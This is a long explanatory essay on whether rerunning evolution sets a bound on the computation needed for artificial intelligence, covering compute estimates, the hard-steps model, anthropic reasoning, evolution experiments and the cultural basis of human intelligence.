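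Shulman and Bostrom think a close copy of nature is unlikely to be the best training environment. A world designed to reward abstract reasoning might produce it sooner than one that mostly rewards fast reflexes and good eyesight. Cotra expects environments to need much less computation to run than the systems that learn in them. This is true of board games, where updating the position takes almost no computation. But people designed these games, and nobody has shown that general intelligence would evolve in a world that simple.

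The omitted computation matters most to anyone who treats 10⁴¹ as an upper limit. If the figure is only a rough guide, it may already be wrong by a factor of a million, and the omission is one more source of error.

### How far today's computers fall short

The research institute Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's language model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers often keep such figures private, so there may have been larger runs. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports researcher Ryan Greenblatt's guess that Anthropic used about 10²⁷ FLOP for its Claude Mythos model. Epoch AI's least certain entries could be wrong by a factor of 30 in either direction, but even that would change the comparison with evolution by only one and a half orders of magnitude.

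| Estimate | Total FLOP | Orders of magnitude above Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ahuja and Schmidt, at the human body's efficiency | 2 × 10⁴⁰ | 14 |
| Cotra, from nematodes | 10⁴¹ | 14 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, cheapest neuron (corrected) | 3 × 10⁴¹ | 15 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, simple neuron | 3 × 10⁴⁴ | 18 |
| Erdil, at Landauer's limit | 10⁴⁵ | 18 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, most detailed neuron | 4 × 10⁵¹ | 25 |
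| Simulation of every molecule on Earth | 10⁶⁰ | 33 |

By Cotra's figure, rerunning evolution would take 200 trillion times the computation used for Grok 4. The largest known data centre, in Memphis, Tennessee, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. At roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip, the data centre would need about two trillion years to finish the rerun, around 150 times the age of the universe.

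The computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. That growth can't last the 20 years or so it would take to close the gap, because training costs have been rising 3.5-fold each year. At that rate, a run that costs $100 million now would cost tens of thousands of times the world's annual output in 20 years. With a fixed budget, developers would have to wait for better chips, which would take more than 80 years if performance per dollar kept improving by 49 per cent a year.

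Grok 4 also learned from human text, so its training compute is weak evidence of how much anyone has used for learning without human examples. Epoch AI estimates that AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, used 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about a millionth of Grok 4's total and 20 orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor.

### What engineers could leave out

Engineers would not need to repeat everything evolution did. Before there were any nervous systems, evolution spent billions of years on the chemistry of cells, including the molecules that supply their energy. Computers run on electricity, so engineers can skip this work. The estimates above already leave it out because they count only neurons, so it can't be subtracted again.

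A genetic algorithm for intelligence could also reduce the neural computation itself, because much of natural selection had nothing to do with intelligence. Parasites and immune systems, for example, keep evolving against each other without either gaining a permanent advantage. The algorithm could ignore disease altogether.

Selection for intelligence was often weak as well. A larger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, and these drawbacks can outweigh its benefits to the animal. Selection is weaker still in dangerous environments, because an animal that will probably die young has little time to benefit from learning. Engineers could keep simulated animals alive and reward them for solving problems. They could also set tests that get gradually harder, which would reward partial progress that brought no advantage in nature.

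Evolution also searches inefficiently. It keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and it can't predict a mutation's effect from the effects of similar ones. A lineage can get stuck with a design that no small change improves, whereas a programmer could notice and try a larger change. Cotra adds that populations were probably far larger than an efficient search would need, because food and territory determined their size. Luck also affected which animals survived, while an artificial test could measure ability with less noise.

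Nobody knows how much computation all this would save. Shulman and Bostrom write that it could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, which would reduce 10⁴¹ FLOP to 10³⁶, 10³¹ or 10¹⁶. A computer running at 10¹² FLOP/s could perform 10¹⁶ FLOP in less than three hours. People have run genetic algorithms on more powerful machines for years without evolving a general intelligence, so either the saving is smaller than that or nobody has found the right setup.

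Researchers can only guess, because the fossil record doesn't preserve how much of the animals' neural computation contributed to human intelligence. They also can't add up the separate savings in computation, because these overlap. For instance, keeping animals alive longer strengthens selection for learning and makes survival depend less on luck. The savings depend most on whether small improvements lead steadily towards intelligence in an artificial world, and nobody can establish that without running much larger searches than today's.

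Many of these reductions in computation also bring in human knowledge, through the rewards, tasks and simulators that people would design. If the designers knew less about intelligence, the search would need more computation, closer to the amount evolution used.

Machine learning provides some evidence that large savings are possible. Cotra compares evolution with AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II and took about 10²³ FLOP to train. At the rate in her estimate, animal brains performed that much computation every hundredth of a second. If training had been no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the earliest animals with neurons. Instead it played a complicated game very well. But it began by imitating human players and learned only one game, so the comparison doesn't measure the saving for general intelligence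 from scratch. Programs that recognise objects and control movement are a better comparison, since evolution selected for those abilities over a long time, and these programs have also needed far less computation than evolution did.

Cotra estimated a chance of about 10 per cent that transformative AI, built with the algorithms of 2020, would need more computation than her evolution hypothesis allows. She thought 25 per cent might be defensible, but not 50. These are personal judgements, and they cover all ways of building such a system, including training on human data. The chance could be much higher for a search without that data.

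### Whether evolution is the right comparison

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objects that AI developers do not work as evolution did. In his view, developers replace the first of Zador's two loops, evolution, by writing the learning algorithm themselves, and leave only the second, lifetime learning, to the computer. The source code then corresponds to the genome, and a training run corresponds to a single lifetime. Byrnes expects developers to keep writing the algorithms themselves, because each test of a new one requires a whole lifetime of learning, which makes automatic trial and error very slow.

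If he is right, a lifetime is a better guide than evolutionary history to how much computation training needs. Cotra also estimated the computation in a lifetime. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for about 32 years, or 10⁹ seconds, performs 10²⁴ FLOP. Grok 4's training took about 500 times as much. Cotra doubted that a lifetime's computation would be enough, partly because babies may be born with useful expectations about faces, language and objects. She gave only a 5 per cent chance to an estimate centred on a thousand times that amount. She also considered a middle case, in which training has to discover only as much information as the genome contains, but by practising skills that take years to learn. She estimated that this would take about 3 × 10³³ FLOP. She was sceptical that researchers could quickly design anything so compact, because they don't know how the genome specifies a brain.

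Experience with automated design supports Byrnes on the amount of compute needed. In 2016, researchers at Google Brain used a program to search for a good network design for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images. Epoch AI estimates that the search used 2.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. Training ResNet-152, which people had designed, on the much larger ImageNet dataset took about 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a two-hundredth as much. The comparison leaves out the researchers' own work, and a design found by search can be reused. But the program only explored variations within a framework people had already chosen, which is a far smaller task than inventing learning from nothing.

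Evolution produced intelligence without a designer, so it remains an existence proof despite Byrnes's objection. But the objection does make 10⁴¹ FLOP a poor forecast of how much compute developers will use, because they replace most of the evolutionary search with their own knowledge of how to build systems that learn. A project without that knowledge would have to run the search.

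## Whether evolution would produce intelligence a second time

The figure of 10⁴¹ FLOP covers only one run of evolution, and one run might fail. Suppose a million planets just like the early Earth each had several billion years for life to evolve. If a species built radio telescopes and computers on nearly all of them, evolution produces intelligence reliably and a single rerun would probably succeed. If this happened on none of them, humans owe their existence to extraordinary luck, and a computer search modelled on evolution might have to start again more times than would be practical.

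Shulman and Bostrom describe two extremes for how easily intelligence evolves. In Non-hard Intelligence, small improvements lead smoothly from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, and intelligence evolves on most planets with life. In Hard Intelligence, workable designs are so rare that intelligence evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. We would find intelligence on our own planet in both cases because of an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observers can make observations only from places where observers arose.

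Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, compares intelligence with sonar. Humans didn't need sonar to evolve, so its presence in other animals is unbiased evidence of how readily it evolves. If sonar appeared on only 1 per cent of planets with observers, we probably wouldn't see it here. Finding it on Earth therefore multiplies the odds that it appears on all such planets, rather than on 1 per cent of them, by 100. Finding intelligence on Earth doesn't support the same inference, because there would be no observers without it.

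The two extremes are hard to tell apart only if the universe is infinite, or so large that observers are bound to exist somewhere. The observable part contains about 10²⁴ stars, so if the chance of intelligence arising on a planet were one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, that part would almost certainly contain no intelligence. If nothing lay beyond it, our existence would be strong evidence against Hard Intelligence.

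### Two ways to reason about being an observer

Philosophers disagree about what people can infer from their own existence. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), observers should reason as if they were randomly drawn from their reference class, the group they count themselves in, such as all humans or all intelligent beings. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), they should also treat their own existence as a reason to favour hypotheses on which many observers exist.

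Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a story. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You know all this, and then discover you are in one of the first ten rooms.

| | Chance of heads before you see your room number | Chance of heads afterwards |
|---|---|---|
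| SSA alone | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| SSA with SIA | 1/101 | 1/2 |

With SSA alone, a low room number favours heads by 100 to 1, because everyone in the heads world has a low number and only 1 per cent of people in the tails world do. With SIA, tails starts out 100 times as likely as heads because it creates 100 times as many people, and the low room number then brings the odds back to even.

If the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, SSA does not change the relative odds of the two extremes, Hard and Non-hard Intelligence, because all such beings come from planets where intelligence evolved, however rare those planets are. SIA multiplies the odds of Non-hard Intelligence by 10¹⁰⁰⁰, because that hypothesis predicts that many times more observers like us. Other evidence that made Hard Intelligence a trillion trillion times more probable would barely reduce that advantage.

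The self-indication assumption (SIA) fits best with intelligence that evolves slowly but fairly reliably, rather than with the easiest evolution imaginable. Humans appeared 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed and see no sign of aliens, and few observers would be in that position if intelligence evolved quickly everywhere. SIA also allows intelligence to be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system.

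The main objection to SIA is that it settles factual questions with almost no evidence. Under SIA, anyone who assigns even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain that we live in one. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) add in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* that SIA would make it hard to reject a theory on which every planet has an absurdly large number of copies on "other planes". The physicist Ken Olum has defended SIA, but Bostrom and Ćirković argue in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption* that his defence fails.

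One difficulty with SSA is that its answers depend on the reference class, and nobody has an agreed way to choose one. In the coin story, if the class contained only people who know they are in the first ten rooms, learning the room number would change nothing. SSA also leads to the "Doomsday argument", which holds that vast numbers of people probably won't live after us, because if they did, we would be surprisingly early. In SSA's favour, *The Self-Sampling Assumption in Science* argues that cosmologists already rely on something like it. In a large enough universe, every possible observation is made by some freak observer, so an observation can count against a theory only if we assume that we are not freak observers.

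*Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) addresses another objection, which Whitmire raised about the origin of life. Whitmire holds that when scientists test a theory against a fact they already know, they should ask how probable the fact was before it happened. On this view, life on Earth was more probable in advance if life starts easily, so its existence is evidence that life starts easily. This reasoning would be right for a planet somebody had picked beforehand, but we are considering Earth because we live on it. If we also assume the same number of planets whether or not life starts easily, Whitmire's calculation shifts the odds by exactly as much as the self-indication assumption (SIA) does, so people who reject SIA have the same reasons to reject his calculation.

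### Hard steps

The date humans appeared provides some evidence even under SSA. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that intelligent life took more than four billion years to evolve, while the Sun will burn steadily for about ten billion. Biology determines one of these times and nuclear physics the other, so it is odd that they are so close. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, we should probably find ourselves on a younger planet. If it usually took far longer than a star lasts, most planets would never produce it, and on the few that did, it would have to appear before the star died, often late in the star's life. Carter thought it too unlikely that the typical time happened to match the Sun's lifetime, so he concluded that intelligence is very rare.

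*The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) uses radioactive half-lives to test the premise that unrelated timescales seldom match. Of about 3,000 half-lives, only 38 are within a factor of ten of one year. But half-lives range from tiny fractions of a second to far longer than the age of the universe, so only a few could be near any given value. Nobody knows whether evolutionary waiting times vary as widely.

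Carter then proposed a model in which intelligence requires n hard steps. These are evolutionary transitions so unlikely that their expected waiting times far exceed the time available. They must happen in order, and once the earlier ones are complete, step i has a constant small chance λᵢ of happening each year. Over a window of T years, a single step succeeds with probability of about λT. Two steps must both happen and in the right order, which gives λ₁λ₂T²/2. For n steps the probability is

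P ≈ λ₁λ₂…λₙ × Tⁿ / n!

so it is proportional to Tⁿ. A planet that stays habitable twice as long has 2ⁿ times the chance of success.

On the planets that do succeed, the dates of the steps behave like n points scattered at random along a line of length T. The points divide the line into n + 1 gaps, whose average length is

T / (n + 1)

The last gap is the time between the final step and the end of habitability. The λs do not appear in this formula, so the spacing of the steps contains no information about how hard they were.

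Suppose a technological species requires four steps in sequence, each with an average wait of 100 billion years, and a planet has 5.5 billion years to complete them. On planets that complete all four, the steps are 1.1 billion years apart on average, so the last should come after about 4.4 billion years, which is close to when humans appeared. The chance that a planet completes all four is (5.5/100)⁴/24, or about one in 2.6 million, so a million Earths would most likely produce no technological species. If the average wait were 10 trillion years instead, success would be 100 million times rarer, but the steps would have the same average spacing on planets that succeed.

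Shulman and Bostrom quote an illustration by the economist Robin Hanson, whose *Must Early Life Be Easy?* (1998) developed these timing tests. People each have one hour to open five locks by random guessing, and the locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. If you see only the times of those who open all five, you can identify the two easy locks, but the other three all seem to take about a quarter or a third of an hour, as would a lock that takes a million years on average.

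The model does limit the number of steps. Carter at first assumed that the Earth would stay habitable as long as the Sun burned steadily, which suggested one or two steps. Later research found that the brightening Sun will probably end complex life in about a billion years. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, puts the resulting estimates between three and six. With seven steps, only 0.8⁷, or 21 per cent, of successful planets would finish with at least a fifth of their window left, so hundreds of hard steps are very unlikely. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall (2022), in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, warn that these counts may be too low, because disasters that undo a step can make the surviving steps cluster together.

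Hard steps should also be rare in recent history. If the evolution of humans was the last of four hard steps, the other three could fall anywhere in the previous 4.5 billion years, and the chance that any of them fell in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees is about 0.4 per cent. One hard step could still have been recent, however, and a single step can be hard enough to make intelligence arbitrarily rare.

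Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reversed Carter's calculation by fixing the steps and estimating how long each one takes on average. Their fullest version has four steps: the origins of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and human intelligence. They assigned equal prior probability to every order of magnitude for the average wait, from the few minutes a bacterium takes to divide up to 10¹⁹ years. To correct for the selection effect, they divided the probability of the observed dates by the probability that all the steps would finish in time.

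Very short waits fit the dates badly, but extremely long waits all fit about equally well. The four-step model ended with 0.03 per cent of its probability on rates that give a planet like Earth more than a 1 per cent chance of producing intelligence. About 89 per cent went to rates that give less than one chance in 10²⁴, at which we would probably be alone in the observable universe.

These results depend heavily on the prior. Even without any dates, the model put 82 per cent of its weight on chances below 1 per cent, and 29 per cent on chances below one in 10²⁴. If no step could take more than about four billion years on average, half the final weight would go to chances above 10 per cent. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider that limit unreasonably strict, since some steps may have needed a rare combination of events, but fossil dates can't show where the limit should be. When the team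 added SIA, the model favoured fast, reliable evolution instead.

The Tⁿ rule also leads to a prediction that astronomers can check. Red dwarf stars last about a trillion years, so if their planets were as suitable for life as Earth, life there would be between 10,000 and 10 billion times as likely to complete the steps. Since we orbit a shorter-lived star, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues expect that something makes red dwarf planets at least 10,000 times less hospitable to complex life.

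### Whether the steps were hard at all

People usually identify hard steps by looking for transitions that happened only once. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) examine the five most popular candidates: the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. They acknowledge that these are spaced fairly evenly, as the model predicts, but dispute that a unique event must have been improbable.

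Some transitions may have happened several times but left only one surviving lineage. More than a billion years ago, the ancestors of plants and algae took in a bacterium that became their photosynthetic machinery. Biologists long treated this as a unique event, until they realised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same thing within the last 140 million years. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, palaeontologists would almost certainly have missed this second case.

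The first lineage to succeed can also stop others from following. It may occupy the available habitats or destroy the conditions that allowed it to arise, as life did when it added oxygen to the atmosphere.

Mills and colleagues also attribute the late arrival of humans to oxygen. People need at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen level to live permanently in a place, and the atmosphere has reliably provided that for only about the last 400 million years, or 9 per cent of the Earth's history. On this account, the planet became suitable for humans only recently, so explaining their late arrival doesn't require an improbable biological step.

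Watson's reply is that the oxygen itself came from a biological invention. Only one group of bacteria evolved oxygen-producing photosynthesis, and that could have been a hard step followed by a long delay while the gas built up. He adds such delays to the model. If they total Δ years, the expected date of the last step becomes

(nT + Δ) / (n + 1)

If T is 5.7 billion years and Δ is 1.5 billion, the expected time for humans to appear is 4.3 billion years with two steps and 4.65 billion with three. Humans appeared after about 4.56 billion, so the best fit falls from four steps to two or three, including the human one. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried a version in which the later steps had to wait for oxygen. This version gave more weight to faster rates, but it still put over 60 per cent of the weight on rates that give less than one chance in 10¹².

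Mills and colleagues show that a transition can be unique without being improbable. This removes much of the evidence for hard steps, but it doesn't show that the transitions were likely, and they don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. Observations of other planets could help test the model. If there are no hard steps, many planets with life should eventually have oxygen-rich atmospheres, while Watson expects astronomers to find almost none.

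For a machine search, when the hard steps in evolution occurred matters more than how many there were, because engineers don't have to repeat the evolution of cells. Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, conjecture that the two real obstacles were the genetic code and symbolic language. In both cases, a code and the machinery to interpret it had to develop together, because neither is much use alone. A machine search could skip the genetic code, but if language was the other obstacle, a search without human examples would still have to get past it.

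### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Observers are bound to find that every ability they needed evolved at least once among their ancestors. This selection effect doesn't undermine the evidence from convergent evolution, in which separate lineages independently develop the same ability, because observers could exist even if those abilities had never evolved in other animals.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like animal with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles, and they use tools and communicate with visual signals. The ancestors of crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago. Without training, a crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line split from ours about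 100 million years ago, use tools and have some sense of number.

Shulman and Bostrom take this as evidence that evolution faced no extremely hard step between the first nervous systems and animals as clever as these. This evidence is useful for AI because most of what engineers would want to copy from brains probably evolved after neurons did.

The lineages' worm-like ancestor already had a nervous system, though, and some feature of its neurons or genes may have been both rare and essential. Eyes show how this could happen. They evolved many times, but all of them use a family of proteins called opsins that the animals' common ancestor already had.

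Animal intelligence may also be a dead end, if a crow's brain is as hard to extend to new tasks as a chess program. Only humans have developed advanced technology. Watson sees no fundamental reason why another species couldn't have done so at any time in the last 500 million years, and he considers the human combination of traits an unlikely evolutionary step.

Mills and colleagues answer that tool use, problem-solving and learned traditions all exist in other animals, so humans differ from them mostly in degree. They also suggest that humans may have eliminated their closest rivals, possibly including the Neanderthals, which could explain why there is no second technological species now. The lack of an earlier one is also weak evidence that such intelligence is unlikely to evolve, because the first civilisation on any planet will find no predecessors.

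Shulman is left with three possibilities. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve from a simple nervous system, there may be a hard step between clever animals and humans, or the ancestral brain may have had an unusually extensible design. If evolution was lucky to find that design, engineers could benefit by copying it, but a search that started from random programs would have to find it again.

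### Experiments that rerun evolution

Biologists can't rerun the evolution of intelligence, but they have rerun the evolution of simpler abilities. In 1988 Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from the same ancestor and fed them all the same mixture of a little glucose, which they could eat, and plenty of citrate, which they couldn't. Blount (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, describes this design as a parallel replay. After about 31,000 generations, bacteria in one population began to live on citrate. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, report that after 30 years none of the other eleven had done so.

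Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, asked whether that population had been lucky with one very rare mutation or whether its earlier history had prepared it. They restarted evolution from frozen samples taken at different points in its past. If one rare mutation was enough, samples of every age should have had the same chance of producing citrate-eaters. According to The Panda's Thumb's *Historical contingency in the evolution of E. coli* (2008), none appeared among 8.4 × 10¹² cells of the original ancestor, or among 9 × 10¹² cells descended from 60 samples of the first 15,000 generations. Later samples were significantly more likely to produce them, so at least one preparatory mutation must have occurred by generation 20,000. National Geographic's *A New Step In Evolution* reports only a handful of successes among 40 trillion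 cells tested, mostly from generation 27,000 onwards.

Some adaptations depend less on luck. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion* found that separate populations adapted in very similar ways, although many mutations helped only bacteria that already had certain other mutations.

The bacterial replays suggest that a machine search should save its progress. In the example with four hard steps, starting afresh each time would take about 2.6 million Earths. If the experimenters could recognise each step when it happened and continue from saved copies, the four steps would take an average of 100 billion planet-years each, or 400 billion in total, which is about 73 Earths. But a step can go unrecognised. The preparatory mutation in Lenski's bacteria did not let them eat citrate, so anyone who had tested only for that ability would have had no reason to keep the bacteria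 that carried the mutation.

Rewards for simpler abilities can help with this problem. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, used Avida, a system in which small computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. The programs could gain an advantage by performing logic functions, the hardest of which required many instructions to work together. Populations often evolved complex functions by building on simpler ones, but only when the simpler ones also brought an advantage. The first programs to perform a complex function differed from their parents by one or two mutations, but from the original ancestor by many.

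In Avida, the experimenters supplied human knowledge by choosing which functions to reward. They did not have to specify an exact route to a complex function, because no particular intermediate function turned out to be essential. Lenski and colleagues also found that some initially harmful mutations later became part of a complex function. A search that immediately discarded every harmful change would have lost them.

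## How much of human intelligence comes from culture

If a rerun of evolution produced people with human brains, they would still have to learn everything that people normally learn from one another. If carers fed and protected a generation of healthy babies but never spoke, demonstrated anything or left a tool within reach, the children would grow up with modern brains but without words, numbers, fire or farming. Their abilities as adults would show how much of human intelligence comes from the brain alone.

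Nobody could ethically test this by experiment, but history gives part of the answer. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, and writing is about 5,000 years old. Brains have changed little since people began to farm, so the difference in ability between a forager of 12,000 years ago and a modern physicist must be almost entirely cultural. The difference between a chimpanzee and that forager is harder to explain, and most of the disagreement is about how to explain it.

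### How culture accumulates

Cumulative culture starts with inventions, most of them small, such as a different wood for an arrow or a mistake that turns out well. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, argues that the obvious improvements to a technique run out within a few generations, and that progress then depends on lucky errors and the occasional successful experiment.

People tend to imitate whoever is visibly skilled or successful, so a better arrow design gets copied more than a worse one. This selective copying spreads useful techniques much as natural selection spreads useful genes, but faster, because people can learn from someone they aren't related to and can switch to copying someone better at any age.

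Copying also loses knowledge. Among the peoples of Tierra del Fuego, making a bone-tipped arrow took 14 steps, seven tools and ten kinds of material. If a learner gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, the chance of getting the whole procedure right is 0.95¹⁴, or 49 per cent. If each generation had only one learner, taught by the one before, the procedure would have less than a one in a thousand chance of surviving ten generations. If ten people tried to learn it in each generation, and the next generation copied someone who had succeeded, that chance would rise to about 99 per cent.

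More accurate copying also helps. With 99 per cent accuracy per step, even the single chain would keep the procedure for ten generations about a quarter of the time. Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, consider accuracy the decisive factor. But people don't always need to copy each other's actions closely. Zwirner and Thornton (2015), in *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, asked chains of people to build baskets that would carry as much rice as possible. Baskets improved as much among people who could only examine earlier baskets as among those who had watched others or been taught, although teaching produced sturdier ones.

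Culture accumulates faster when people combine existing techniques. Suppose two isolated groups each know 20 techniques, all different from the other group's. Each group can try combining 190 pairs. If the groups meet and pool their techniques, they can try 780 pairs, including 400 that neither group could try before. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* presents a model in which migration between groups produces new inventions in this way, and small changes in population size have disproportionately large effects on the number of techniques.

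### Toddlers, apes and a puzzle box

Researchers compare small children with apes to see what human brains contribute before culture has had much time to act. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues gave the same tests to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Ten tasks were about the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward or choosing the larger quantity. Six were social, such as following someone's gaze or solving a problem after a demonstration.

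| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |

If humans were more intelligent in general, the children should have done better on both kinds of task. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans evolved special skills for learning from others, and that children use these skills to acquire everything else. On this view, a child who grew up without any culture would develop few distinctively human abilities.

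The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. The children did better than the apes on three of the four tasks about cause and effect, so their advantage may be in understanding hidden causes, including other people's thoughts. They had also been talking for about a year, so culture had already influenced them. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, and we can't infer much from a toddler's tie with a nearly grown chimpanzee about how well the toddler would reason at twenty, with or without teachers.

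The physical tests may also be too coarse to detect differences in intelligence. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 18 macaques and baboons did about as well as apes on the same tests. Even the social advantage may not be wholly innate. *Information-seeking in humans and great apes* (Moore, 2025) discusses the idea that human babies attend to people because they can't yet move around and explore alone, as chimpanzees of the same age can.

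Dean, Kendal and colleagues, in *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, tested whether groups could build on earlier discoveries. Their puzzle box had three stages, each of which depended on the one before and gave a better reward. A user had to slide a door, then press a button to slide it further, then turn a dial.

One of 33 chimpanzees had reached the third stage after 30 hours with the box, and no capuchin monkey reached it in 53 hours. Of 35 children aged three and four, 15 reached it within two and a half hours. The children told each other what to do, copied each other's actions and gave away 215 of the stickers they had won, while the animals never voluntarily shared a reward. Every child who reached the third stage had received instruction or gifts or had mostly copied others. Seven of the eight children who solved nothing had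 not received instruction or gifts and had not mostly copied others.

*Young children fail to generate an additive ratchet effect* points out that the experiment had no comparison group of children working alone, so some of them might have solved the box without help. Dean and colleagues argue that a clever child can't cause other children to teach or be generous, so cleverness can't explain why the children who received the most help got furthest. But a keen child who stays beside the box will probably try more often and receive more help.

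Chimpanzees are better at learning from each other than these results imply. In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024) gave two groups of chimpanzees, 66 animals in all, a kind of vending machine. To get food, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer, hold it open, put the ball in and push the drawer shut. None managed it in three months. The researchers then trained one animal in each group, and 14 others learned the skill, all after watching it at least nine times. One chimpanzee saw it more than 400 times and never learned. Apes can therefore learn a skill they failed to invent, but so slowly and unreliably that a long series of improvements would be hard to sustain.

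### People who grew up without a language

Children who spent years in isolation are a poor guide to how much of intelligence comes from culture, because we can't separate the effects of missing culture from the effects of abuse. The best-known modern case is Genie, a Californian girl whose father kept her confined until she was 13. She later learned many words but never mastered ordinary grammar. However, her father had also beaten and underfed her, and nobody knows whether she was developing normally before the isolation began.

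Deaf people in hearing families offer better evidence, because many grow up with food, affection and company but no language they can perceive. They communicate with their relatives through gestures they invent, known as homesign, which is more than mime but less than a full language. *Simultaneous structures in sign languages* describes how homesigners can use separate gestures for the path and the manner of a movement. Unlike children who learn an established sign language, they don't usually make one gesture after the other to describe the same movement.

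The absence of language affects more than communication. *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* examines whether deaf adults in this position understand that someone else can believe something untrue, and finds that a lifetime of watching people interact was not enough to develop this understanding. It seems as basic as any part of human intelligence, yet people don't reliably acquire it without language, even when they live among others.

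Deaf children in Nicaragua created a language after they began attending school together. Before the 1970s, deaf Nicaraguans had little contact with one another. A school for deaf children then opened in Managua with about 25 pupils. *The organization of verb meaning in Lengua de Señas Nicaragüense (LSN)* counts 251 deaf pupils there by 1983, while *Community interactions and phonemic inventories in emerging sign languages* gives more than 400, including those at a vocational school for adolescents. The teachers concentrated on lip-reading in Spanish, but according to *Birth of a Language in the Backlands of Brazil*, the pupils developed a shared vocabulary of signs outside lessons, in places such as the school bus and the playground.

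Later arrivals learned Nicaraguan Sign Language from the earlier ones and changed it. *Referential shift in Nicaraguan Sign Language* traces how signers show which character in a story is acting. They moved from naming the character to using positions in space, which can also show where the characters are relative to each other.

A generation without teachers would therefore probably develop a language soon, provided its members grew up together. Prokopenko and colleagues conjecture that symbolic language was one of evolution's two great obstacles. If it was, the difficulty lay in evolving brains that could invent a language, because groups with such brains can do so within decades. The Nicaraguan children did have help, however, because they had seen the gestures of hearing people, and a modern society fed them, housed them and brought them together. Nothing in their history suggests that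 they would also have worked out farming or arithmetic in the same few years.

### How groups lose skills

A community also has to keep what it invents. Henrich modelled how a community's ability to keep its inventions depends on the number of learners. Each generation tries to copy its most skilled member. The most common result is worse than the original by an amount a, which is large for skills that are hard to learn. A second parameter, b, measures how much the copies vary.

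Henrich assumes a lopsided distribution, the Gumbel, in which a few copies turn out much better than the rest. In a group of N learners, the best person is then on average b × ln N above the mean. The average copy is 0.577b better than the most common one. So learners gain b × ln N by choosing the best model and lose a − 0.577b in copying, which makes the change in mean skill per generation

Δz = −a + b(0.577 + ln N)

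Skill holds steady when this is zero. The smallest group that can maintain a skill is therefore

N* = e^(a/b − 0.577)

Suppose a is 8 and b is 1. The threshold is then e^7.423, or about 1,670 learners. A group of 4,000 would improve by 0.87 units per generation, while a group of 1,000 would lose 0.52. For an easier skill, with a at 5, the threshold is about 83 learners, so both groups would improve. A shrinking population should therefore lose its hardest skills and keep its simple ones.

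Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians used about 24 kinds of tool, while people across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more. Tasmanians were making bone tools at least 18,000 years ago, but these became rarer over time and disappeared about 3,500 years ago. Stone tools improved slightly over the same period. Henrich estimates that 800 to 1,000 of the approximately 4,000 Tasmanians at European contact were available to learn any one skill.

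A cold climate doesn't explain the losses, because the people of Tierra del Fuego lived somewhere colder and had bows, nets and sewn canoes. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians, and they kept in contact with larger groups to the north. One piece of Henrich's evidence is doubtful. He took the disappearance of fish bones from Tasmanian sites about 3,800 years ago as a sign that people had stopped fishing, but the earlier bones may have come from the stomachs of seals.

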